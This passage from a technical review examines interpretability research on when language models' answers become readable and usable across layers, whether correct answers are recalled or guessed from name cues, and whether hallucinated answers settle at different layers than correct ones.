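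Li and colleagues interpret the changes as evidence that the answer signal found by the logit lens affects the output. The choice of strength $\alpha$ makes this interpretation hard to judge. A value of 1 removes the component, but they also tried 3, 5 and 10 and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. At a strength of 10, the component is reversed and nine times its original size. Such a large change can damage the model's text in general. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model began a coherent solution and then repeated fragments of the answer word, and in another it produced only fragments. That model had solved 98.3% of the ProsQA problems, so almost any damage would count as a change in correctness.

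The ablation lacks a control that makes an equally large change along a random direction. In Rana's experiment, random changes late in the network altered up to 34% of the replies. His models and measure were different, but the result shows that the output can change even when the intervention doesn't target the answer. The ablation would be more convincing if it lowered the correct answer's score much more than a random change did and left the rest of the text intact.

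### When an available answer becomes ready

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, test both whether an answer can be read from a state and whether later layers can use that same state to produce it. They gave 16 models a total of 24,300 short Python programs, each with a single-digit result. They call an answer *available* at the first layer where a linear probe identifies the correct digit, and *ready* at the first layer where the probe and the model's remaining layers both produce that digit.

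To test the remaining layers, the researchers use a variant of Patchscopes. They run the model on the program and a question about its result, and save the state at the last position. They then insert that state at the same layer of a run on the question alone and let the model continue. Given only the question, the model scores some digits higher than others, especially 1, so they subtract the scores from an unpatched run. Any correct digit must then come from the inserted state, since the second run does not include the program.

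By this measure, answers in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B became available to a probe an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth, before they were ready for later layers to use. The average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth across the 16 models. Across the six kinds of program, answers became available at 10–19% of the depth and ready at 42–52%.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. An answer can't be ready before it is available, because readiness also requires the probe to be correct. Noise can therefore lengthen the gap but never make it negative. The probe's first correct answer may also be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues checked this by requiring two or three correct layers in a row. The average gap stayed around ten layers, although under the three-layer rule a quarter of the answers that had counted as ready no longer did.

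A state might also fail in the new prompt only because it doesn't fit there. To check, the researchers kept the original prompt and blocked the question from attending to the program after a given layer. Accuracy rose across layers in nearly the same way as it had with inserted states (a correlation of 0.98). But when they inserted states into a different prompt, "The value of x is", and allowed any token as output, the model gave the correct digit only 20–44% of the time at the layer where the answer counted as ready, though this was still 21 percentage points more than at earlier layers. States therefore do become more usable around that layer, but how usable they are depends on the prompt that receives them.

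Qwen2.5-Coder-7B never reached readiness on 8,255 programs but still gave the right digit on 17.7% of them, compared with 10% for random digits. Even at the last layer, the readiness test identified only 28.4% of these correct answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rest depended on the original context. That can't explain a failure at the last layer, because no attention remains there, so the inserted state must give the same scores as in the original run. The mismatch must come from the scoring, for example from the subtraction, so the test misses some answers that were ready.

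A model can also have the right answer ready at one layer but output a wrong one. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached readiness but output a wrong final digit in 14–36% of cases, depending on the kind of program. In a sample of these cases, the researchers mixed the state from the ready layer into the state two layers later, at a weight of 30%. This corrected 48% of the answers on average, but it also made 4–40% of previously right answers wrong. In a smaller set of such errors, they removed only the part of one layer's attention output that favored the wrong digit over the right one. This corrected 17% of the cases in which attention had contributed most to the error, while removing a random direction corrected none. The effect is much smaller than the 55% peak in the ablations by Li and colleagues, but it is better evidence that a particular signal affects the answer.

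### Why a usable answer doesn't reveal its origin

A successful patch at layer 20 shows that the state at that position already contained enough to produce the answer, so the answer arrived there no later than layer 20. The earliest layer is harder to establish, because later layers may have overwritten a failed patch, or the model may already have found the answer at another position. In Rana's four models, the last position begins to have a specific influence on the answer around the onset layer, which agrees with the jump in readability.

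The later layers can work from the result alone, however the model produced it. Rana's centroid for Argentina is the average of the model's states for all questions it answered with "Argentina", including wrong answers and lucky guesses. It identifies new cases of that answer well, and moving a state to this centroid makes the model output "Argentina" without looking up the person in the question. If a copied or added answer works as well as a recalled one, a successful patch can't be evidence of recall.

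The layer at which an answer becomes usable can also change even when the required calculation stays the same. Chen and colleagues compared programs that used a loop with programs that spelled out the same updates line by line. The answers became available at similar layers, but those of the spelled-out programs more often failed to become usable. In one group of 70 pairs, copying the MLP outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the spelled-out run closed 83% of the gap in the correct digit's logit, but corrected only 13 of the wrong outputs. Part of the difference therefore lies in these two late MLPs, but the experiment doesn't show how the model calculated the digit.

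To study how a model reached its answer, researchers have to intervene before the answer exists, for instance by disturbing the subject of a question and following the effect through positions and layers. Even this doesn't fully separate recall from guessing, because a model depends on the tokens of a person's name whether it recalls the person's citizenship or guesses it from the sound of the name.

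Patching can still help interpret a difference in settling depth. If recalled answers settle earlier than guessed ones under a lens, a researcher can match the two groups on answer word and final confidence, then check whether patching the recalled answers' states also transfers the answer from an earlier layer. The same check can be used to compare runs with and without a user's opinion. If only the lens shows a difference, the two groups may differ only in how early the answer can be read out through the unembedding.

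## Right answers guessed from cues in the question

A language model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. This example comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024). Both routes give the same right answer, so checking whether the answer is correct can't show which one the model used. By intervening inside models, researchers have found differences between recalled facts and answers based on such cues. But there appears to be no published study showing that recalled and guessed answers settle at different layers when both are right.

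### How much a name can help

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found that BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, guessed some answers from names. It gave French as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To measure how much names helped, they deleted questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This lowered the smaller BERT's accuracy from 29.2% to 22.3%. They also asked BERT in which language, city or country each part of a person's name is common, and deleted the question if the right answer was among the top three replies. Accuracy then fell to 20.2%. A version of BERT that received a vector for the subject instead of its name lost less than one point in total, so the remaining questions were not simply harder.

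A name that hints at the right answer doesn't prove that the model guessed. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's \`Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Enrico Fermi, whose Italian name makes Rome a reasonable guess for his birthplace. A model may also have learned that he was born there, in which case the name and the stored fact both raise the probability of "Rome".

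### The PRISM recipe

Saynova and colleagues designed a method called PRISM to collect clear examples of recall and of other kinds of prediction. They applied it separately to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because models differ in what they know and in which cues they follow. It uses three tests:

- The prompt must state an incomplete fact, and the predicted word must be of the right type, such as a place after "was born in".
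- The prediction must survive rewording. It counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five phrasings of the question.
- The prediction must not match a surface cue. The researchers check whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name, whether the model lists it among the top ten places where that name is common, and whether it stays in the top ten when "He", "She" or "It" replaces the subject.

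They also estimate whether the model has memorized a fact from the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019, with a cutoff of 1,000. Together, these criteria define four scenarios:

| Scenario | Subject of the prompt | Which predictions qualify | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Any Wikipedia article | The next word isn't a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the |
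| Guesswork | Real but obscure | Appears for only one phrasing | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics | Invented | Confident, matches one type of cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine |
| Exact recall | Real and better known | Confident, correct, matches no cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |

Only the answers in PRISM's exact recall group have to be correct. The heuristics group can't contain right answers because its subjects don't exist, so PRISM doesn't compare recalled right answers with guessed right answers. It probably wouldn't classify the Lindgren example. If the model lists Sweden as a country where her name is common, PRISM excludes her from exact recall, and she doesn't qualify for the other fact groups because she is real and famous.

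The method also accepts a model's second and third choices as predictions. The model doesn't output these, so they have no settling depth in the usual sense.

The cue checks can still show how mixed a set of right answers is. Saynova and colleagues applied them to 1,209 correct predictions by GPT-2 XL that earlier research had treated as recalled facts. They found a possible cue in 510 of them, or 42%. Only about 478 had no detected cue and were about a subject popular enough that the model had probably memorized the fact. A check can show only that a cue was available, so the model may still have recalled some of the 510.

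### Where interventions change the prediction

Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing to find the states that matter in each scenario. They add noise to the subject's tokens, which usually lowers the probability of the original prediction. They then restore one state at a time from the undisturbed run and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noised}}|}.$$

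If noise lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 and restoring one MLP output raises it to 0.5, the effect is 0.5.

In a separate experiment, they blocked the last position's attention to parts of the prompt, nine layers at a time. The percentages below are approximate peak falls in the prediction's probability in GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | Most important states in causal tracing | Fall when subject is blocked | Fall when other words are blocked |
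|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token | 80% | 15% |
| Heuristics | None stands out | Almost none | 20% |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the last token | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modelling | Late layers at the last token | 7% | 50% |

The causal tracing results for the two Llama models led to the same conclusions. For exact recall, they are consistent with the view that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about the subject. For guesswork, they suggest late processing at the last token.

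Saynova and colleagues also attribute heuristic predictions to late MLPs at the last token, but based on a different analysis. They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP sublayer and checked whether the top token was the model's prediction. In the heuristics group, the top token for late MLPs was often the predicted one.

Blocking the subject had surprisingly little effect on heuristic predictions. Even in the examples with a name cue, where the answer has to depend on the name, the probability fell only slightly. The information may have passed through layers outside the blocked window or through the words between the name and the last token. Saynova and colleagues say that the small effects need further analysis.

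Averaging over mixed examples can hide these differences. When the researchers combined roughly equal numbers of recalled, heuristic and guessed predictions, the middle-layer peak reappeared, although two thirds of the examples did not show it on their own. Differences in probability may explain part of the contrast between guesswork and recall. States at the last token have larger effects in guesswork than in recall, and they also had larger effects in a separate set of low-probability predictions.

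The pattern of effects can help show how the model made an individual prediction. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the effects at three token positions across all layers. It was right 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For Llama 2 7B, it labelled 87% of exact recall examples as recall, but also 9% of heuristic ones. A recall label therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9.5, which would raise a 50% probability of recall to 90%.

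That figure may not hold for right answers in general. The network could partly be detecting whether a subject is real or invented. If the researchers split the examples at random, different phrasings of the same fact were in both the training and test data.

### An important layer is not a settling layer

Causal tracing measures where restoring a hidden state recovers the model's prediction. It doesn't measure settling depth, and a difference in one doesn't imply a difference in the other.

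Suppose that in a 48-layer model, an MLP at layer 17 retrieves a person's birthplace, Sweden, at the last token of their name. Attention moves this information to the last position at layer 32, where "Sweden" becomes the top prediction. For another person, the model guesses "Sweden" from the name, using an MLP at layer 32. Causal tracing would highlight different layers and positions in the two cases, but both answers would settle at layer 32.

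The logit lens results from PRISM don't give a settling depth either, because they describe what each sublayer adds, while settling depth depends on the sum of everything added so far. A late MLP that writes "Sweden" may be putting that answer in the lead or strengthening a lead it already had. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which also relies mainly on the logit lens, describes the same difficulty in distinguishing between recalling a fact and amplifying one already recalled.

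If late MLPs produce most guesses, guessed answers should settle late. But a name in the question is available from the first layer, so an answer based on it could also become the top candidate early.

### What the name reveals before the onset

Rana's experiments give some evidence for such an early signal. Before the onset layer, where answers suddenly become much easier to read at the last position, 20–55% of answers can already be identified from the states, depending on the model and layer. This share doesn't grow as the onset approaches. When Rana replaced each state with counts of the two- to four-character sequences in the question, compressed to 256 numbers, 11–18% of answers could be identified from spelling alone. Some of the early signal may therefore come from the name's spelling, and Rana suggests that the rest may reflect what the model already associates with the name.

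The spelling control probably underestimates how much a name reveals, because it learned from only about half of Rana's 2,256 facts, while a language model's training text contains vast numbers of names. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites a classifier built on 57 million contact lists that reached an F1 score of 0.795 (1 is perfect) across 39 nationalities. But some names fit several nationalities, and *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) gives the example of "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. A guess can also draw on recall, for example if the model retrieves facts about a famous person with a similar name.

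The last token of a name can also hold a cue to the answer. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained probes on the last token of each subject in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right answer ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 at the best layer. At layer 0, the probe's only input is the embedding of the name's last token, which no layer has yet combined with the rest of the name.

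Some of the 0.44 may come from answers that are common for everyone, since the questions include a person's gender and century of birth. The embedding could also store actual facts. In small transformers trained on random facts, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the subject embeddings encoded the answers and the MLP selected the one the question asked for. If large models do something similar for distinctive surnames, a signal at layer 0 could be the start of recall rather than a guess.

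This makes an early settling depth ambiguous. If the name suggests the right country, "Sweden" may be the top answer from an early layer, and the model may retrieve the stored fact only later. The retrieval leaves the top answer unchanged, so the permanent-match rule still records the early layer. If the name suggests the wrong country, the same retrieval would replace that country with the right one, and the answer would settle late. Two recalled facts could have very different settling depths just because of the names in the questions.

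### Near misses and gaps in knowledge

Rana also tested whether a model's states show that it was close to the right answer when it gave a wrong one. He repeated the wrongly answered questions as multiple choice, with four options in four different orders. He counted a wrong answer as a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of the orders, and as a gap otherwise. Picking independently at random would make about 5% of the wrong answers near misses. The share was 6% in Llama-3.2-1B and more than half in the three larger models (52% for Gemma-2-9B, 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60% for Llama-3.1-8B).

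Rana compared three scores for telling near misses from gaps. The centroid rank is the right answer's place in a list of the possible answers, ordered by how close each answer's centroid (the average state for that answer) is to the question's state at the onset layer. The output rank is the right answer's place when the list is ordered by the model's final probability for each answer's first token. Confidence is the average log-probability per token of the reply.

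He measured their performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen near miss gets a better score than a randomly chosen gap, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three near misses rank 1, 2 and 5 and two gaps rank 4 and 8, the near miss ranks better in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

| Model | AUC of centroid rank at the onset | AUC of output rank | AUC of confidence |
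|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Depending on the model, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 for near misses and 4 to 8 for gaps. So the onset layer already contains about as much of this information as the output does. The comparison with confidence is less fair, because both rank scores can be computed only when the right answer is already known. They can therefore help researchers study errors, but can't flag a near miss when nobody knows the answer.

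*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) also supports the idea that models often fail to produce facts they have. It reports that frontier models encode nearly all the tested facts but struggle to recall many of them. But a near miss can also be a guess. If a person has a Japanese-sounding name and Japan is the only Asian country among the options, the model can choose Japan without knowing anything about the person. The same cue could move the state closer to Japan's centroid. Repeating the test with names that don't suggest the answer would show how much of the result depends on such cues.

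Even without this problem, the test compares two kinds of wrong answer at one fixed layer, so it doesn't show whether right answers settle at a different layer when the model guesses them than when it recalls them.

### Finding right answers that are guesses

Comparing settling depths requires right answers with reliable labels, and newer studies show that these are hard to obtain. Invented names, which PRISM uses for its heuristics group, can differ from real ones in ways unrelated to knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, found that the number of tokens in an athlete's name partly separated known athletes from invented ones, with an AUC of 0.61–0.68. Real but unfamiliar people are a better comparison, and a measure of the models' activations separated them from familiar people with an AUC of 0.97–1.00. But a model can be familiar with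 a person and still guess that person's birthplace.

Other research treats every right answer as recalled, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) does with 3,506 right answers from Llama-3-8B. For wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention to the subject of the question and measured how much the output changed. Applied to right answers, the same test could find those that depend mostly on the rest of the question, but it would not separate recall from a guess based on the subject's name.

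Asking about the same person under a different name is more informative. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 14,672 facts, using alternative names from Wikipedia. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Answers changed more often with aliases and abbreviations than with small spelling differences. If a model still answers correctly when given an alias that doesn't suggest the answer, it is more likely to have recalled the fact. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the model may not connect the alias with the person.

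A second model can be a stronger control than spelling. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains probes on the states of different models to predict whether an answer is correct. This helps distinguish information that any model could extract from the question from information specific to the model that answers it. Researchers could adapt the method to names by checking how often a model that doesn't know the person still predicts the right country. If the second model's states identify the country as well as the original model's early states do, the early signal is not evidence of recall.

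Testing separately whether a model has stored a fact isn't enough, because the model may not use that fact when it answers. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2026) found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters often followed surface cues when comparing two entities, even when they had accurate numerical knowledge. Models with 32 billion parameters used their numerical knowledge more when it was more reliable. A model can also work out a right answer without recalling it directly or guessing it from a name. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the paper behind Calderon and Yona's article, describes how a model that reasons in writing could use related facts about Manchester to work out where the band Oasis first played.

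Researchers could avoid many of these problems by controlling what the model learns. They could train a model on biographies of invented people with Swedish-sounding names, and state the birthplace for only half of those born in Sweden. If the model answers "Sweden" for the other half, it is right, but it can only have guessed. Some biographies would have to pair a Swedish-sounding name with a birthplace elsewhere, to check that the model recalls the birthplaces it was taught. The answer word and the phrasing would then be the same for recalled and guessed answers, and the researchers could match the answers on final confidence before comparing the layers at which they settle.

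## Correct answers and hallucinated ones

Right answers are easy to separate from wrong ones with an answer key, but hard to divide into recalled and guessed ones. Many studies therefore compare the layers at which correct answers and hallucinated ones, which are fluent but false, settle. In an early experiment, the difference was clear enough to detect hallucinations with 88% accuracy. Later work has mostly failed to confirm a general difference. Its direction depends on the readout, it is small when every answer is an option letter, and it nearly disappears among answers that the model gives with high confidence.

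### One fact, several wordings

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, wrote up to four phrasings for each of 24 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a country's capital. They gave more than 30,000 prompts using these phrasings to Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. When the model answered one phrasing correctly and another wrongly, they assumed that it knew the fact but had failed to recall it for the other phrasing. This assumption is not always safe, because the model may have guessed the right answer from the subject's name. Comparing the two runs keeps the subject and the correct answer constant, which few other studies do.

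In one pair of prompts, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

In runs that ended in an error, the correct token ranked first under the logit lens on only 31% of prompts on average, even at the layer where it did so most often. The average in successful runs was 78%. Most of these errors therefore seem to start with a failure to retrieve the answer. In some runs, the correct token rose in rank in the middle layers and then fell, and late MLPs contributed to the fall.

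### Two lenses, opposite orders

Jiang and colleagues then followed the token the model actually produced. Correct tokens became probable at around layer 20 under both lenses. Hallucinated tokens appeared only in the last two layers under the logit lens, but before layer 20 under the tuned lens. In the Barrow example, the tuned lens gave the hallucinated token some probability from the first layer.

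In the researchers' account of the two results, a correct answer passes through a point where the model extracts the fact, while a wrong answer is a guess from the early layers that the model turns into output only at the end.

The reversal could also arise because hallucinated answers may begin with more common words than correct ones. The correct answer about Barrow begins with "mathematics", and the hallucinated one begins with "not", a very common word. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 errors by hand and found that 109 named a wrong entity, 38 expressed uncertainty and 57 were irrelevant text, so many of the hallucinated tokens were probably ordinary words. The tuned lens favors common words in early layers and the logit lens favors rare ones, so common words would settle earlier under the tuned lens and later under the logit lens, even if being wrong had no effect on when an answer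 settles. Repeating the comparison using only the errors that name a wrong entity would test this.

The detector was a simple classifier (a linear support vector machine) that took the output token's probability at every layer as input. Using the probabilities from both lenses, it correctly labelled 87.9% of answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, 87.8% from Llama-2-13B-chat, 86.5% from OPT-6.7B and 82.2% from Pythia-6.9B.

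These figures don't show that the timing was informative. Each curve ends with the model's final probability for the token, which Jiang and colleagues report was usually lower for hallucinated tokens. They did not test how well that probability alone would identify hallucinations. They also split the curves into training and test sets at random, so the training set could have included other phrasings of facts in the test set.

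### Five models and eleven datasets

Kim and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, on five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. Their tuned-lens readout covered only the answer letters, so right and wrong answers came from the same few tokens.

In every model, the average probability of the chosen letter rose sharply at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. After the rise, it stayed lower for wrong answers. The distribution of settling depths also peaked at similar layers in both groups.

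The researchers then calculated the correlation between settling depth and wrong answers for each model and dataset. A positive value means that wrong answers tend to settle later. They write that 80% of the correlations are below 0.300 and 97% are above zero, but in their table of 85 correlations, 27 exceed 0.300 and four are negative, so the correct figures are 68% and 95%. The effect is somewhat stronger and slightly less consistent than they describe. Three of the four negative values come from the two Mistral models answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ).

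The 85 correlations average 0.23. If half the answers were wrong and the settling depths of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff on depth would classify about 59% of answers correctly. The strongest correlation, 0.484 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on science questions, would give about 71%.

Wrong letters settle slightly later than correct ones here, whereas Jiang and colleagues, using the same kind of lens, saw hallucinated tokens appear earlier than correct ones. The two studies used different rules and different kinds of question, but the reversal fits the explanation that common words caused the early hallucinations.

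Kim and colleagues also found that the gap between wrong and right answers was wider on datasets where a model scored further above chance. The trend was significant for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct but not for the two largest models. Kim and colleagues suggest that more competent models may adapt their processing to uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that when a model scores near chance, most of its right answers are lucky guesses, which should settle much like wrong ones, while on easier datasets most right answers rest on knowledge. The trend would then be weak evidence that known answers settle earlier than guesses, although a model is usually also more confident in answers it knows.

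### Wrong, uncertain and guessed answers

Kim and colleagues use wrong answers as examples of uncertain ones, which works only for some models. An answer is wrong if it doesn't match the facts, and uncertain if the model gives it a low probability. A model can therefore guess correctly or give a wrong answer a high probability.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, show how often these categories come apart. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and to the versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The confidence of an answer with $T$ tokens was the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities,

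$$\bar p = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T},$$

and an answer counted as confident if this was at least 0.95. The results for Mistral-7B were:

| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Less confident and right | Less confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,378 | 97 | 9,256 | 10,525 |
| Instruction-tuned | 4,133 | 1,366 | 5,125 | 11,605 |

In the base model, about 80% of right answers fell below the confidence threshold, and only 4% of confident answers were wrong. After instruction tuning, a quarter of confident answers were wrong. The number of confident errors grew 10- to 35-fold across the five models. Some counts differ between the paper's tables, but the increase is large in all of them.

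These confident errors are also stable. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers for each one, the model kept giving the same false answer in 68% of cases. A stable answer can still be a guess. One model said Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, and a model that has learned only that Fleming wrote spy novels could make that guess every time.

A model can also answer wrongly after coming close to producing the right answer, as Rana's near misses suggested. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probability of every token that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, this total was at least 0.2 in 16–47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size.

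In about four fifths of these cases, the model's first token fit the right answer and the error came later, as when it writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Such cases made up 12–37% of all wrong answers, depending on the model. The settling depth for "Adam" can't distinguish the error from the correct answer, because both begin with that token. A study of free-form answers therefore has to measure the token where the right and wrong answers first differ.

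### Comparing answers with equal confidence

Huang and colleagues came closest to making the comparison that separates timing from confidence. They included only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 and used the logit lens to find the layer from which the answer's first token remained the top prediction. They sampled 500 correct answers per model but only up to 500 wrong ones, because the base models made few confident errors.

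| Model | Layers | Mean settling layer: wrong, right | Mean final probability of the token: wrong, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 32 | 27.94, 27.19 | 0.892, 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 28.36, 27.26 | 0.948, 0.971 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 32.12, 31.59 | 0.922, 0.949 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 36 | 35.34, 35.35 | 0.961, 0.984 |

On average, both right and wrong answers settled at 85% of the model's depth or later, and their trajectories largely overlapped. Compared with right answers, wrong ones settled about one layer later in the tuned Mistral, half to three quarters of a layer later in the base models, and at the same layer in the tuned Qwen. Huang and colleagues conclude that the internal states give no early warning of a confident hallucination.

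Comparing only confident answers removes any difference in settling depth between right and wrong answers that comes only from confidence. Suppose that 80% of confident answers and 30% of less confident ones settle before layer 25, whether they are right or wrong. If 70% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones are confident, then 65% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones settle early, so early settling has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favor of a right answer. Among confident answers, the ratio is 1, because 80% of both right and wrong answers settle early.

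The data from Huang and colleagues fit this pattern fairly well. Within the confident group, they also measured the AUC of each signal for telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Signal | Mistral-7B, tuned | Qwen3-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Settling layer | 0.608 | 0.499 |
| Final probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the final layer | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Even within this narrow range of confidence, the final layer's output distinguishes correct answers from hallucinated ones better than the settling layer does, and in Qwen the settling layer doesn't help at all.

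The remaining effect in Mistral may come from confidence too. The threshold limits the range of confidence, but the first token's final probability still averages 0.971 for right answers and 0.948 for wrong ones. A researcher could test whether the settling layer adds information beyond confidence by pairing right and wrong answers that have the same final probability, or by adding the settling layer to a classifier that already has that probability. Huang and colleagues report neither test.

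The source of the question could have a similar effect. In one set of counts for the tuned Mistral, 72% of confident errors came from PopQA, compared with 50% of confident right answers. A rule that labelled every PopQA answer as wrong would have an AUC of about 0.61, as high as the settling layer's.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the overlap. The tuned Qwen's answers settle at layer 35.3 of 36 on average, which leaves almost no room for a difference. The logit lens could also miss an earlier difference that a tuned lens might show. The paper's main text applies the final normalization before the unembedding, but a formula in its appendix leaves it out, so the readout it used is unclear. Only about a tenth of the tuned Mistral's wrong answers are confident, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

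A model's internal states can contain information about correctness that the settling layer doesn't show. From layer 8 onward, linear probes on the states of Mistral-7B checkpoints separated confident right answers from confident errors with an AUC of 0.73–0.82. Some of what the probes detected could be the source of the question or how well known its subject is, instead of correctness.

If recalling a fact makes a model both settle at an earlier layer and become more confident, comparing answers at equal confidence hides part of the real effect of recall. The comparison still shows whether settling depth adds any information beyond the output probability, and for these two models it adds very little.

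### Real and invented objects in image captions

A study of models that describe images suggests the opposite. In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) examined captions from three 7-billion-parameter models: InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. They compared words for objects in the picture with words for objects the model had invented, and concluded that the models settle on the truthful words at earlier layers.

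They didn't measure a settling layer, though. They took the set $S_K$ of the $K$ most probable tokens in the final output, usually 40, and used the logit lens to add up the probability of the whole set at each layer:

$$M_K(\ell) = \sum_{w \in S_K} p_\ell(w).$$

This sum was higher for truthful words at around layers 20 to 30, and the difference held for sets of 20 to 80 tokens. But a high sum doesn't show that the word itself ranked first, and the sum also depends on the model's confidence. If the final distribution is concentrated on one word, the middle layers may be more concentrated too, which would make the sum higher at every layer even if the truthful and hallucinated words first rank at the top at the same layer. Fazli and colleagues did not compare words with equal final probability.

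Other differences between the real and invented objects could contribute. Invented objects often appear late in a long caption, where the model is continuing more of its own text, and their names may be rarer or more common than those of the real objects. The order matches what Jiang and colleagues found with the logit lens, so it would be worth checking whether a tuned lens gives the same order.

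Fazli and colleagues used the signal during generation to decide how strongly to mix a state from the start of the caption into later states. They mixed it in more strongly when the average of $M_K$ over all layers was low. This version had the lowest average rate of invented objects on a standard captioning test, below a version with constant strength and five other methods. The signal is evidently useful, but using final confidence instead might work as well.

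### Answering or abstaining

When a question has no answer, the correct response is to say so. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and abstaining. Their questions included some with no definite answer, and others where the researchers or the dataset's creators had left out necessary information. Just before the model writes its first token, they compare the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer, $z_{c^*}$, with the highest among tokens that begin a phrase like "I don't know", $z_{a^*}$:

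$$\Delta = z_{c^*} - z_{a^*}.$$

A positive margin means the model will probably answer, and the margin's sign matched the full response in 97.6% of cases. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or above.

The researchers split the margin into the contributions of each attention head and MLP. On unanswerable questions, the contributions favored answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to answer or to abstain. In the runs that ended in abstention, the margin fell sharply only after that point.

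Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by giving each one an adjustable gate and training the gates to widen the margin on answerable questions and narrow it on unanswerable ones. A median of 5% of components mattered. Those that favor answering were concentrated in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining. Moderately strengthening the components that favor abstaining made the models abstain more, but no amount of strengthening eliminated the unsupported answers.

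These results suggest that "I don't know" should settle later than an invented answer, because the model favours answering until late in the network. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare right and wrong answers to questions that have answers, but their results still matter for such comparisons. Jiang and colleagues counted uncertain replies as hallucinations, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' study such replies would often be correct. A study that counts both invented answers and expressions of doubt as errors could find that errors settle earlier or later, depending on how many of each it contains.

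A model's internal states also predict whether it will answer much better than they predict whether the answer is right. For Gemma 3 27B, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a peak AUC of 0.95 for a probe that predicts the decision to answer or abstain, and 0.64 for one that predicts correctness. The model's own confidence signals reached 0.59 for correctness, so the probe added little.

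### Do detectors beat final confidence on new data?

A detector can get more information from the whole trajectory than from the settling layer alone. To show that the extra information helps, the detector should outperform a classifier trained only on final confidence, and do so on a dataset the detector wasn't trained on. No published detector considered here clearly does both.

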